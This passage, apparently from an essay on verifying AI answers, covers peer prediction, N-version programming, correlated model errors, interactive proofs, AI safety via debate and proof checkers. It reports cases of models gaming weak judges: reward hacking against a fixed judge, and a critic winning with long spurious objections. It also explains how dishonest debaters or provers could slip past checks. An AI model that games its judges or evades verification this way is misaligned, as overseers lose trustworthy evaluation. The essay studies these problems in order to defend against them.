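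A verifier that knows how reliable the witnesses are can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that their reports are true, without measuring coherence. It can't determine that probability from coherence alone if it doesn't know their reliability.

### Paying agents to agree

Witnesses can also have reasons to misreport what they saw. *Peer prediction* schemes aim to get honest reports when nobody can check them, by paying each agent according to how its report compares with the others'. The main example in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) is students grading each other's essays.

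Suppose half the essays are good, and a student who reads one carefully judges it correctly 80 per cent of the time. The simplest scheme gives a student 1 point when their verdict matches another randomly chosen student's, and 0 otherwise. If everyone reads carefully and reports honestly, two verdicts match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Honest reporting is an *equilibrium*, meaning that no student can gain by being the only one to change strategy (leaving aside the effort of reading).

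Everyone writing "good" on every essay without opening it is also an equilibrium. Every verdict then matches and everyone earns the full point, but the grades contain no information about the essays. A student who instead reads the essays and reports honestly will match the others only half the time.

Later schemes take the rate at which two students' verdicts match on the same essay and subtract the rate at which they match on different essays. Writing "good" every time now earns 1 − 1 = 0, while honest grading earns 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. But suppose half the essays are long, and length has nothing to do with quality. If every student calls the long essays good and the short ones bad, their verdicts always match on the same essay and match half the time on different ones. They earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, more than the 0.18 they would earn by grading honestly.

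Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme of this kind can avoid the problem in general if it computes payments from the reports alone, without advance knowledge of how the agents' observations are distributed. Suppose students could report on either of two things, such as length and quality, and the scheme pays at least as much for agreeing on the first as on the second. In a class where the first is irrelevant and takes no effort to observe, while the second is relevant and does take effort, every student does better by reporting the first. The scheme can't prevent this because nothing in the reports indicates which observation the teacher wanted, a weakness it shares with contrast-consistent search.

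### Spot checks with and without peer prediction

A teacher can remove the ambiguity by having an assistant grade some of the essays. In a *spot-checking* scheme, the teacher checks each student's verdict against the assistant's with probability *p*, and otherwise pays the student a fixed amount. Gao and colleagues asked whether replacing the fixed payment with peer prediction would allow the assistant to grade fewer essays. They proved that it would not, under a condition met by every peer-prediction scheme of this kind that they knew of.

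In the essay example, suppose the assistant is always right, reading an essay takes effort worth 0.03 points, and the payment for a checked verdict again subtracts the match rate on different essays. An honest student earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on a checked essay, and a student who judges by length earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If the assistant checks a share *p* of the essays and the payment for unchecked ones is fixed, reading is worthwhile when 0.3*p* exceeds 0.03, which means checking more than 10 per cent of them. Reading is then the best choice whatever the other students do.

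If peer prediction sets the payment for unchecked essays, honest grading pays everyone at least as well as grading by length only if

0.3*p* + 0.18(1 − *p*) − 0.03 ≥ 0.5(1 − *p*),

which requires *p* to be at least 56 per cent. (The teacher could instead check often enough that grading by length stops being an equilibrium, but that takes 66 per cent.) The fixed payment gives students no reason to coordinate, whereas peer prediction pays them to, and the spot checks then have to outweigh that payment.

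Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute the conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. They measure a scheme by the share of tasks that pure spot-checking would have to check to motivate the same effort at the same cost. They simulated 50 agents who labelled data, with error rates taken from a real labelling job, and competed for payments based on rank. When the aim was moderately high effort, the simplest agreement scheme did better than checking 60 per cent of the tasks. At low effort, peer prediction did much worse, because comparing an agent with careless peers yields mostly noise.

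They trace the disagreement to three features of the earlier model. It added up payments task by task, whereas a tournament can motivate more effort for the same money. It fixed the payment for a checked task, although the number of checks needed depends partly on how large a reward the teacher can offer. In the essay example, doubling that payment would cut the necessary checks from 10 per cent to 5. The model also assumed that agents who make no effort all see the same irrelevant signal.

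The first two points are good reasons not to treat the theorem as a conclusion about peer prediction in general, but the third can be used to argue either way. In the simulations, agents who make no effort answer at random and independently, and all agents report what they observe, so they can't coordinate on a signal such as essay length. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that easily observed signals remain a strong objection in practice. Their example is people paid to judge a language model's answers, who can tell how authoritative an answer sounds much more easily than whether it is true. One proposed remedy pays careful agents for predicting the easily observed signals as well as for making their own judgements. This assumes that a careful agent can see what a careless one sees.

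### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers have relied on agreement between separately written programs since the 1970s. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program to the same specification, and the system runs all the versions at once and uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, two of them will almost never fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Working separately, twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a heavily tested reference program. The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed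 on fewer than 1 per cent of inputs.

If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Joint failures occurred on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. Students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line.

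The students had not copied one another. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others. If two programs never fail on 90 per cent of inputs, and each fails independently on a tenth of the rest, then each fails 1 per cent of the time overall. If their failures were independent across all inputs, they would fail together once in 10,000 inputs. The actual rate is 0.1 × 0.1², or once in 1,000. Programs written without any contact between the programmers can therefore fail together ten times as often as their separate failure rates suggest.

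Voting was still worthwhile. A single program failed on average on about 700 inputs in a million. Calculations from the published counts show that if three programs were chosen at random to vote, at least two would have failed on about 37 inputs in a million, a nineteenfold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, that figure would have been about one in a million. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because a single bad program produced half of all the failures.

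Knight and Leveson warned that the method's reliability may be lower than the theory predicts, but they did not conclude that it never works. They also cautioned that their result came from one small program. Some advocates of the method objected, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that several objections misdescribed what they had done. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence where safety engineers most need it. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that two versions fail together less than once in a billion runs would take about three billion runs without a joint failure.

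The question has become practical again because language models have made programs easy to write. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have started experimenting with generating many versions of a program from one specification. Whether those versions fail independently depends on how much the models that write them have in common.

### Shared errors among language models

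In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether combining answers from different language models improves accuracy. They collected 25 answers to each question from each of five open models, which came from three families and ranged from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. The yes-or-no questions covered facts, common sense, difficult expert topics, and events after the models' training. Neither majority voting nor any of the four other methods they tried for combining answers was consistently more accurate than a single answer.

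The team also tested whether the models resembled one another for reasons other than shared knowledge. They gave the models 10,000 random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, with no right answer. Some pairs of models still made the same choice more often than expected by chance, with a κ of up to 0.35. Since κ adjusts for how often each model picks each letter, a shared tendency to pick one letter wouldn't produce this result. The models must have been responding to the same strings in similar ways.

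If every pair among *n* equally accurate votes has correlation ρ, the average of the votes is as noisy as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.35, five models are worth about two independent votes, and no number of models is worth as many as three. This illustrates the cost of correlation but doesn't estimate it for real questions, because 0.35 was the highest figure for any pair and came from meaningless inputs.

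The most direct evidence of shared errors comes from mathematics, where a problem has many possible wrong answers. On problems from the MATH collection that several models got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53 per cent of the time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also cite two papers from 2025. Kim and colleagues found that different models that erred on the same question often chose the same wrong answer, and Goel and colleagues found that errors become more correlated as models become more capable and their training more similar. If that continues, the most capable models, which developers would most like to use as checkers, will be the least independent.

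The voting results are weaker evidence than they look. All the methods did no better than chance on events after the models' training, but five models with no information would do the same even if their errors were completely independent. On 100 factual questions, voting over one model's answers raised its accuracy from 74 to 80 per cent, with a margin of error of about eight points. Samples of this size can't rule out a useful gain. The expert questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers discarded questions that leading models had answered correctly, so it contains unusually many questions that models get wrong together.

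### Asking the agents to predict one another

One of the methods Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested was designed for cases where the majority is wrong. In this *surprisingly popular* method, which Drazen Prelec and colleagues published in 2017, each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method then picks the answer that turns out more popular than predicted.

In the standard example, people say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80 per cent wrongly say yes and expect 95 per cent of people to agree with them. The other 20 per cent know that the capital is Harrisburg and that most people will get it wrong, so they predict that 80 per cent will say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 = 92 per cent. Only 80 per cent said yes, so "no" is more popular than predicted and the method picks it.

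The method needs a minority who know the answer and also know that the majority doesn't. The language models seldom met this condition. They predicted one another's answers well, but the gap between predicted and actual votes favoured the right answer on some sets of questions and a wrong one on others. On the 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, reversing the method's choice gave the right answer 80 per cent of the time, but someone without the answers couldn't have known when to reverse it. An appendix to the same paper says that the method produced large gains on these questions, but its figures for the individual models show no such gains.

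### When a different agent helps

A second agent is more useful when it brings evidence that the first one lacked. In the experiments by Liao and colleagues, for example, the second model helped because it ran the calculations as a program. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues expect combined answers to become more truthful if the models can use tools or look things up, if developers train them on separate data or for different goals, or if a verifier learns from externally labelled examples.

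Even agents with similar weaknesses can expose one another's errors when they disagree. When Knight and Leveson wrote, the control system for the Airbus A310's wing flaps and slats ran two different programs and disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much. The aircraft could still land by other means. A railway control system in Gothenburg turned the signals red when its programs disagreed. Neither system had to decide which program was right. In Knight and Leveson's data, a randomly chosen second program failed on only about 13 of every 700 inputs on which the first one failed. Comparing the two would have exposed about 98 per cent of the first program's failures, although the one bad program also raises that figure.

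This works only where stopping is safe, and it misses failures in which both programs make the same mistake. The rate of agreement does not show how many such failures there are. Suppose two models are each right on 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions and err independently. They agree about 90 per cent of the time, and 99.7 per cent of their agreed answers are right. Suppose two other models are each right on only 60 per cent of questions, and both are wrong on 35 per cent. They also agree 90 per cent of the time, but only 61 per cent of their agreed answers are right. Someone who checked twenty agreed answers from each pair against a trusted key would expect to find about eight errors from the second pair and probably none from the first.

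## Interactive proofs and debate

A verifier with no trusted key can still reject false answers if it controls the questions. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with modest computing power questions a *prover*, which may be far more powerful and may lie. Lecture notes from MIT trace the idea to work by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff in the mid-1980s. Their verifier exchanges messages with the prover rather than only reading a finished proof, makes random choices, and tolerates a very small probability of error. The graph check with the hidden coin is an example.

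### The sum-check protocol

Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, introduced the technique behind the sum-check protocol. It lets a verifier check the sum of a polynomial's values over every combination of zeros and ones without adding them up. Such sums can count things. Take the statement "*x* or *y*", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The polynomial

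*g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* − *xy*

equals 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false, so its four values add up to 3, the number of cases in which the statement is true. Nobody needs a protocol to add four numbers, but a statement with 60 variables has 2⁶⁰ cases, more than a billion billion.

The example uses arithmetic modulo 11, which keeps only the remainder after division by 11, so 15 counts as 4. The numbers from 0 to 10 form a *field*, a set in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero). In this field, two different lines meet at no more than one of the eleven possible points.

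An honest prover claims that the sum is 3, and the protocol runs as follows.

1. The prover sends the sum with *x* left open, *s*₁(*X*) = *g*(*X*, 0) + *g*(*X*, 1) = *X* + 1. The verifier checks that *s*₁(0) + *s*₁(1) = 1 + 2 = 3.
2. The verifier draws a random number from the field, say 3, and sends it to the prover. The claim is now that *g*(3, 0) + *g*(3, 1) equals *s*₁(3), which is 4.
3. The prover sends *s*₂(*Y*) = *g*(3, *Y*) = 3 − 2*Y*. The verifier checks that *s*₂(0) + *s*₂(1) = 3 + 1 = 4.
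4. The verifier draws a second number, say 5, and evaluates the polynomial itself: *g*(3, 5) = 3 + 5 − 15 = −7, which is 4 modulo 11. The prover's line gives *s*₂(5) = 3 − 10 = −7, also 4, and the verifier accepts.

Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the sum is 4. An easy way to lie is to answer truthfully about a different polynomial, *x* + *y*, whose four values do add up to 4. The prover sends 2*X* + 1, which passes because 1 + 3 = 4. The challenge 3 turns the claim into 7, and the prover sends 3 + *Y*, which passes because 3 + 4 = 7. These answers are all consistent, so the verifier catches the lie only in the last step, where the prover's line gives 8 and the verifier's own calculation gives 4.

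*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) calls this final check the most crucial part and notes that it is the only time the verifier computes the polynomial itself. All the earlier steps check the prover's messages for consistency, and no number of them could have distinguished *x* + *y* from *x* + *y* − *xy*. The value *g*(3, 5) connects those messages to the actual polynomial. Checking it takes little computation, since the verifier only has to evaluate the polynomial at one point and does not need to know the sum.

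The anchor would be useless if the prover could predict the challenges. A prover that knew the first challenge would be 3 could send the line 3*X* + 6. Its values at 0 and 1 are 6 and 9, which add up to 15, or 4 modulo 11, as the false claim requires. Its value at 3 is also 15, or 4, which is the true value there. The prover could then tell the truth for the rest of the protocol and pass. The challenges do not have to be secret, but each must come after the prover has committed to a line.

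With unpredictable challenges, a false claim becomes true only if the verifier happens to draw the point where the prover's line meets the true one. That has a probability of at most 1/11 in each round, so the lie survives both rounds with probability at most 1/11 + (10/11)(1/11), or about 17 per cent. For *n* variables, polynomials of degree at most *d*, and a field of *q* elements, *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives the general bound as

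*nd*/*q*.

A large enough field makes this as small as one likes. With 60 variables, degree 20 and a field of 2⁶¹ − 1 elements, it is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶.

The verifier must also check the degree of each message. Otherwise, the dishonest prover could send a polynomial of degree 10 that equals 2 at 0 and agrees with *X* + 1 everywhere else. Its values at 0 and 1 sum to 4, as claimed, yet it gives the true value at ten of the eleven possible challenges.

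Later work extended the technique to every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A verifier can therefore check answers that it could not work out itself in a reasonable time.

### Two provers who cannot communicate

Another way to constrain a dishonest prover is to question a second one separately. Suppose a map has four towns with a road between every pair, and two provers claim that the towns can be coloured with three colours so that no road joins two towns of the same colour. The claim is false, because every town is joined to the other three, so four colours are needed. The verifier picks one of the six roads at random and asks the first prover for the colours of the two towns it joins. It then picks one of those towns at random and asks the second prover for that town's colour. It accepts if the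 first prover's two colours differ and the second prover gives the same colour as the first for the town they were both asked about.

If the provers cannot communicate, the second prover's answer can depend only on which town the verifier asks about. These answers form a fixed colouring of the map, in which at least one road joins two towns of the same colour. The verifier picks such a road with probability at least 1/6. The first prover must then either report two identical colours or disagree with the second prover about at least one of the towns, and the verifier has an even chance of asking the second prover about that town. Each round exposes the lie with probability at least 1/12, so the provers pass 60 rounds with probability at most (11/12)⁶⁰, or about 0.5 per cent.

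If the two provers can communicate, the first can tell the second which road the verifier chose. They can then pass every time by choosing two different colours for its towns and choosing again each round. A single prover that answered both questions could do the same.

These provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, and may even be two copies of the same program, as long as neither has access to the other's question. They therefore don't need the kind of independence that votes or witnesses need. Software can meet the condition by keeping the copies apart. Two separated provers also let a verifier check claims whose full written proofs would be exponentially long. Lund and colleagues say their technique played a pivotal role in that result also.

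### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a second AI system do the questioning. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, so each agent has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say experiments must settle whether this is true in each setting.

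Counting primes illustrates the game. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 173. Since the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after ten splits only one number is in dispute. The judge only has to check the additions and whether that number is prime.

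The additions are consistency checks, and the test of the last number is the anchor. Bob has the same role as the random challenges in the sum-check protocol. If he pointed to a correct half rather than the incorrect one, Alice could answer honestly from then on and the judge would accept her false total. Debate therefore needs an opponent who wants to find the error and is able to.

Irving and colleagues generalize by replacing the human judge with any polynomial-time algorithm, one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can settle only problems it can solve quickly. If one agent may present evidence, the judge can settle any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Each further turn lets an agent respond to the previous reply. With a polynomial number of turns, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems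 solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, if both agents play perfectly. Irving and colleagues describe this result as an analogy and do not expect real systems to play perfectly.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little of the debate the judge has to read. Alice writes down every intermediate result of a computation, and Bob points to one that does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice, the disputed result and its two inputs. For a circuit of *s* logic gates, that is at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million gates.

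The judge also needs some facts that neither debater can falsify. Irving and colleagues observe that two agents cannot usefully debate the result of a coin toss that nobody reveals. In their experiment, the judge was a program that classified handwritten digits from a few pixels. The debaters chose which pixels to reveal and could pick misleading ones, but they could not change any. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

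### Obfuscated arguments

The theorem assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power. If his computing power is limited, he may know that Alice's argument contains an error but be unable to find it. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it came up in practical trials of debate.

The standard example is a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but no known fast method finds its factors. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false, but he cannot tell which. She then divides the interval he picks into ten more, and the process repeats. If Bob guesses through five levels, he follows the error to the end once in 100,000 debates, and Alice wins the others although both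 know she is wrong.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a dishonest one that does exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form a person could judge, which the original debate game avoided by expanding only the disputed part.

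### Prover–estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) keep the short debates, but Bob no longer has to find the error and only has to say how likely each claim is to be true.

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
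3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution for the subclaims, which says how likely each combination of true and false is.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's distribution and works out whether the original claim would then hold. Alice gains if Bob's earlier probability was wrong in the direction she predicted, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2. In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw.

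In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice can only guess which one is false, so on average she cannot profit from Bob's probabilities. He has expressed his uncertainty correctly without factoring the number.

Suppose instead that Bob is dishonest and gives Alice's true claim a probability of 20 per cent. If he then admits that her subclaims are probably true, his new probabilities contradict his old one, and she collects the difference. If he denies one of the subclaims, she pursues it until he contradicts himself or a person settles the question. The payments grow each round, so catching him late makes up for her earlier losses. Most of these payments are for inconsistencies in Bob's estimates, but they constrain him only because the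 last round compares an estimate with something he does not control.

Bob could still hide a large error by spreading it across many subclaims. Suppose Alice's claim requires all ten subclaims to be true. Bob says there is an 80 per cent chance that exactly one is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This is consistent with the 20 per cent he gives the whole claim, but it gives each subclaim a 92 per cent chance of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice pursues, she finds an error of only eight percentage points.

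The theorem therefore needs an assumption called *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim changes with probability at most ε. The ten-part argument has ρ = 10. A conclusion that rests on a majority of studies is more stable. If 8 of 12 studies favour a drug, an adversary must overturn two of the 8 to remove the majority. If it chooses the two at random, it overturns each of the 8 with probability 1/4, so ρ = 4.

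The guarantee has two parts. If Alice can answer every subclaim in her argument and the argument is ρ-stable, she can earn on average at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) from an honest answer, where *d* is the depth of the debate, whatever Bob does. On the other side, for any strategy of Alice's there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average earnings to

P(Alice is right)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η can be as small as one likes if Bob has enough computing power. Soundness does not depend on stability. An honest Alice whose only argument is unstable may lose, but a dishonest one gains nothing from making her argument unstable.

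The size of Bob's strategy is the weak point. With *q* subclaims in each round and a question of length *n*, the bound on that size is proportional to *q*2^(3*q*)*nd*²/η². Going from four subclaims to ten raises the factor 2^(3*q*) from about 4,000 to about a billion. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256, so the guarantee is useful only if η is smaller than that, which puts 1/η² above 65,000. The bound may be far above what is necessary, but it hardly supports describing Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's. The proof also constructs his strategy with a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists but doesn't give a practical way to find one.

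The result also concerns averages over many questions. It shows that training would reward Alice for being right, which is less than a promise that the judge is right in each debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that some correct arguments, such as mathematical proofs, depend on every step, and they suggest sending those to a machine proof checker. (In July 2026 they corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability in the wrong way. Three of the co-authors found and fixed it.)

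### Debates between people and between models

The first experiments used reading comprehension. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer questions about a story. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate did help when the debaters could quote from a story that the judge could not see, and Khan and colleagues got a similar result with language models in 2024. The usual comparison was *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text. This suggests that part of the benefit came from the quotations, which anchored the arguments to the text. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues gave the judge all the information and found smaller, uneven gains.

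Elasky and colleagues tested debate without hidden information. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows the percentage of problems that each model solved alone, and the change in the judge's score when the critic took part. The score counts the judge's accuracy on right and wrong solutions equally.

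| Debater | Judge | Debater alone (%) | Judge alone (%) | Change with critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 | 65.2 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 | 59.0 | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 | 12.5 | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 28.8 | +15.7 |

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. Most of the benefit came from rejecting more wrong solutions, with false accepts falling by 7 to 10 points. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less after seeing a critique, treating the critic's opinion as testimony. Elasky and colleagues note that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Rebuttals made no measurable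 difference, so one independent critique gave almost all of the benefit.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report a more encouraging result for people. They asked members of the public to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technical development, then to read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and choose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate, but fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent with consultancy.

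The improvement is statistically significant, but guessing would score 50 per cent. The published percentages fit 38 and 53 right answers from 92 people, and in a group that size 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, scored 65.3 per cent.

Debate had mixed effects on language-model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though this could be due to chance. Panels of models did no better than single models. In panels of identical models, lone dissenters abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. This is evidence against the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for these judges, but the effect reversed in panels of different models.

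### Training against a weak judge

Debate is meant for training, where a model adapts to its judge over thousands of attempts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. Its only reward came from a smaller, weaker Gemini model that judged the solutions and never changed. The experimenters had the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

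Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less related to the truth. The same divergence appeared when developers trained models on their own majority votes. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, whose reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without a critic and 77.3 when the model was trained on the true answers.

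The stability matters more than the two-point gain because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the model learned to exploit it sooner, but a rebuttal from the solver offset this.

The debate had to be restricted before it worked. In preliminary trials, the critic learned to write longer and longer objections, which the judge tended to believe, and soon it won almost every debate whether the solution was right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words, and they expect critics to normally exploit the judge without some such restriction. The limit also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error in full. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic still won with spurious objections.

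### A model that questions another model

*Trust but Verify* comes closest to an interactive proof between language models. The prover gives an answer and breaks its argument into three to five claims. The verifier can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the claim it finds weakest, and the exchange lasts up to twelve turns. The system reports an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover has not changed it. The paper calls this selective prediction, because the aim is to know which answers to trust.

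The near-chance verdicts on Humanity's Last Exam mentioned in the first section came from weaker pairs of models. The table compares them with the strongest pair, and with two pairs on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. All figures are percentages. The last two columns are calculated from the others and count every answer that the system did not report as rejected.

| Test | Prover and verifier | Reported | Reported answers right | Other answers right | False-accept rate | False-reject rate |
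|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 77 | 84.2 | 52.2 | 52 | 16 |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43 | 97.6 | 62.8 | 5 | 46 |
| Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 15.2 | 22.3 | 33 | 77 |
| Last Exam | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | 67 | 41.4 | 37.1 | 65 | 31 |
| Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52 | 59.0 | 31.0 | 39 | 33 |

On GPQA, the reported answers were much more accurate than the others. But Haiku 4.5 still accepted about half of the wrong answers, and the reported ones were mostly right because the prover was mostly right. GPT-5.4-mini was much closer to sound, but at the expense of withholding nearly half of the right answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, the answers Haiku accepted were less accurate than the rest. *Trust but Verify* suggests that Haiku challenged what it vaguely recognised and accepted what it could not evaluate at all.

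Checking only for consistency was more accurate than questioning by Haiku, but it took more calls to the model. When Sonnet 4.6 answered each GPQA question eight times, all eight answers agreed on 72 per cent of the questions, and 91.5 per cent of those answers were right, compared with 84.2 per cent for questioning. The two methods caught different errors. Questioning filtered out 8 of the 12 wrong answers that Sonnet gave all eight times. On the 107 questions that passed both checks, 96.3 per cent of the answers were right.

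### Conditions that language models do not meet

In a sound interactive proof, a false claim that survives each round with probability at most *q* survives *T* rounds with probability at most *q*ᵀ. If *q* is 40 per cent, five rounds reduce the risk to about 1 per cent. This requires the 40 per cent limit to apply to every false claim in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The sum-check protocol meets this condition by drawing a new challenge each time. A language model acting as the verifier, however, has the same gaps in its knowledge in every round. Suppose it lacks the knowledge to see the flaw in 30 per cent of false claims, and misses the flaw in the others one time in seven. It misses 40 per cent of false claims in the first round, but about 30 per cent still survive after five rounds because more questions will not expose the flaws it lacks the knowledge to see.

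The theorems also cover any prover, including one that knows exactly how the verifier works. *Trust but Verify* assumes a prover that defends the answer it considers best, so its error rates are weak evidence about a prover that is trying to deceive. Training is a harder test, and a model can fail it, as when the critic learned to win by writing at length. In the sum-check protocol, nothing the prover writes can affect the value of *g*(3, 5), but a language-model judge has to read the argument before it decides, so the argument can influence the check itself. Keeping the judge's parameters fixed, as Kenton and colleagues did, does not prevent this.

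Software can meet some of the other conditions. It can keep two provers apart, and it can wait until a model has written out its whole argument before picking a random step for an expert to examine. But a random pick will usually miss a single fault, as with the conference schedule. In the sum-check protocol, a prover who claims a false total has to send polynomials that are wrong at almost every point, so almost any challenge exposes the error. Errors in an ordinary-language argument do not spread like this. Debate makes up for that only when the opponent can find the faulty step and the judge can recognise it.

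## Proof checkers, tests and other external checks

An external check, unlike a language-model judge, relies on something a persuasive argument cannot affect. Suppose an AI agent has written a program that calculates how far a steel beam sags under a load. A proof kernel can confirm that the program's formula follows from the theory of elastic beams. A test can run the program on a beam whose sag engineers already know. An engineer can hang a weight from the real beam and measure the sag.

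A program can pass any of these checks and still be wrong about something. The proof holds for any beam that fits the theory, but this beam may not fit it. The test covers only the cases somebody chose to run. The measurement reflects the real beam, including rust that the theory leaves out, but only for one load on one day and only as accurately as the gauge allows.

### The kernel of a proof assistant

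In a proof assistant such as Lean, a user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. Most of the software helps construct the proof, and a language model may write all of it. Nobody has to trust that software or the model, because a small program, the *kernel*, checks the complete formal proof from the beginning. Every step must be an instance of a fixed rule. For example, before accepting *B* from a proof of "if *A* then *B*" and a proof of *A*, the kernel checks that *A* is the same statement in both.

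A pass from a proof checker certifies that the theorem follows from the axioms and definitions it uses. A verifier should also look for added axioms and for "sorry", a keyword that lets a Lean user leave a gap in a proof. An added axiom such as 0 = 1 would make every statement provable.

Users have found bugs in the kernels of several proof assistants. But a kernel is short enough for people to read, whereas some of the proofs it checks run to a million lines. Programmers have also written separate checkers for Lean proofs, so a verifier can run the same proof through more than one checker.

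### What the formal statement says

A proof checker's kernel cannot determine whether a formal theorem expresses what its author meant. Suppose a bank wants a proof that no withdrawal can leave an account below zero. A programmer represents the balance *b* and the withdrawal *w* as natural numbers in Lean, and states that *b* − *w* is at least zero. Lean accepts a proof for every *b* and *w*, even if the bank has no rule against withdrawing more than the balance. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and 3 − 5 equals 0. The theorem is true, but it does not show that the bank prevents overdrafts.

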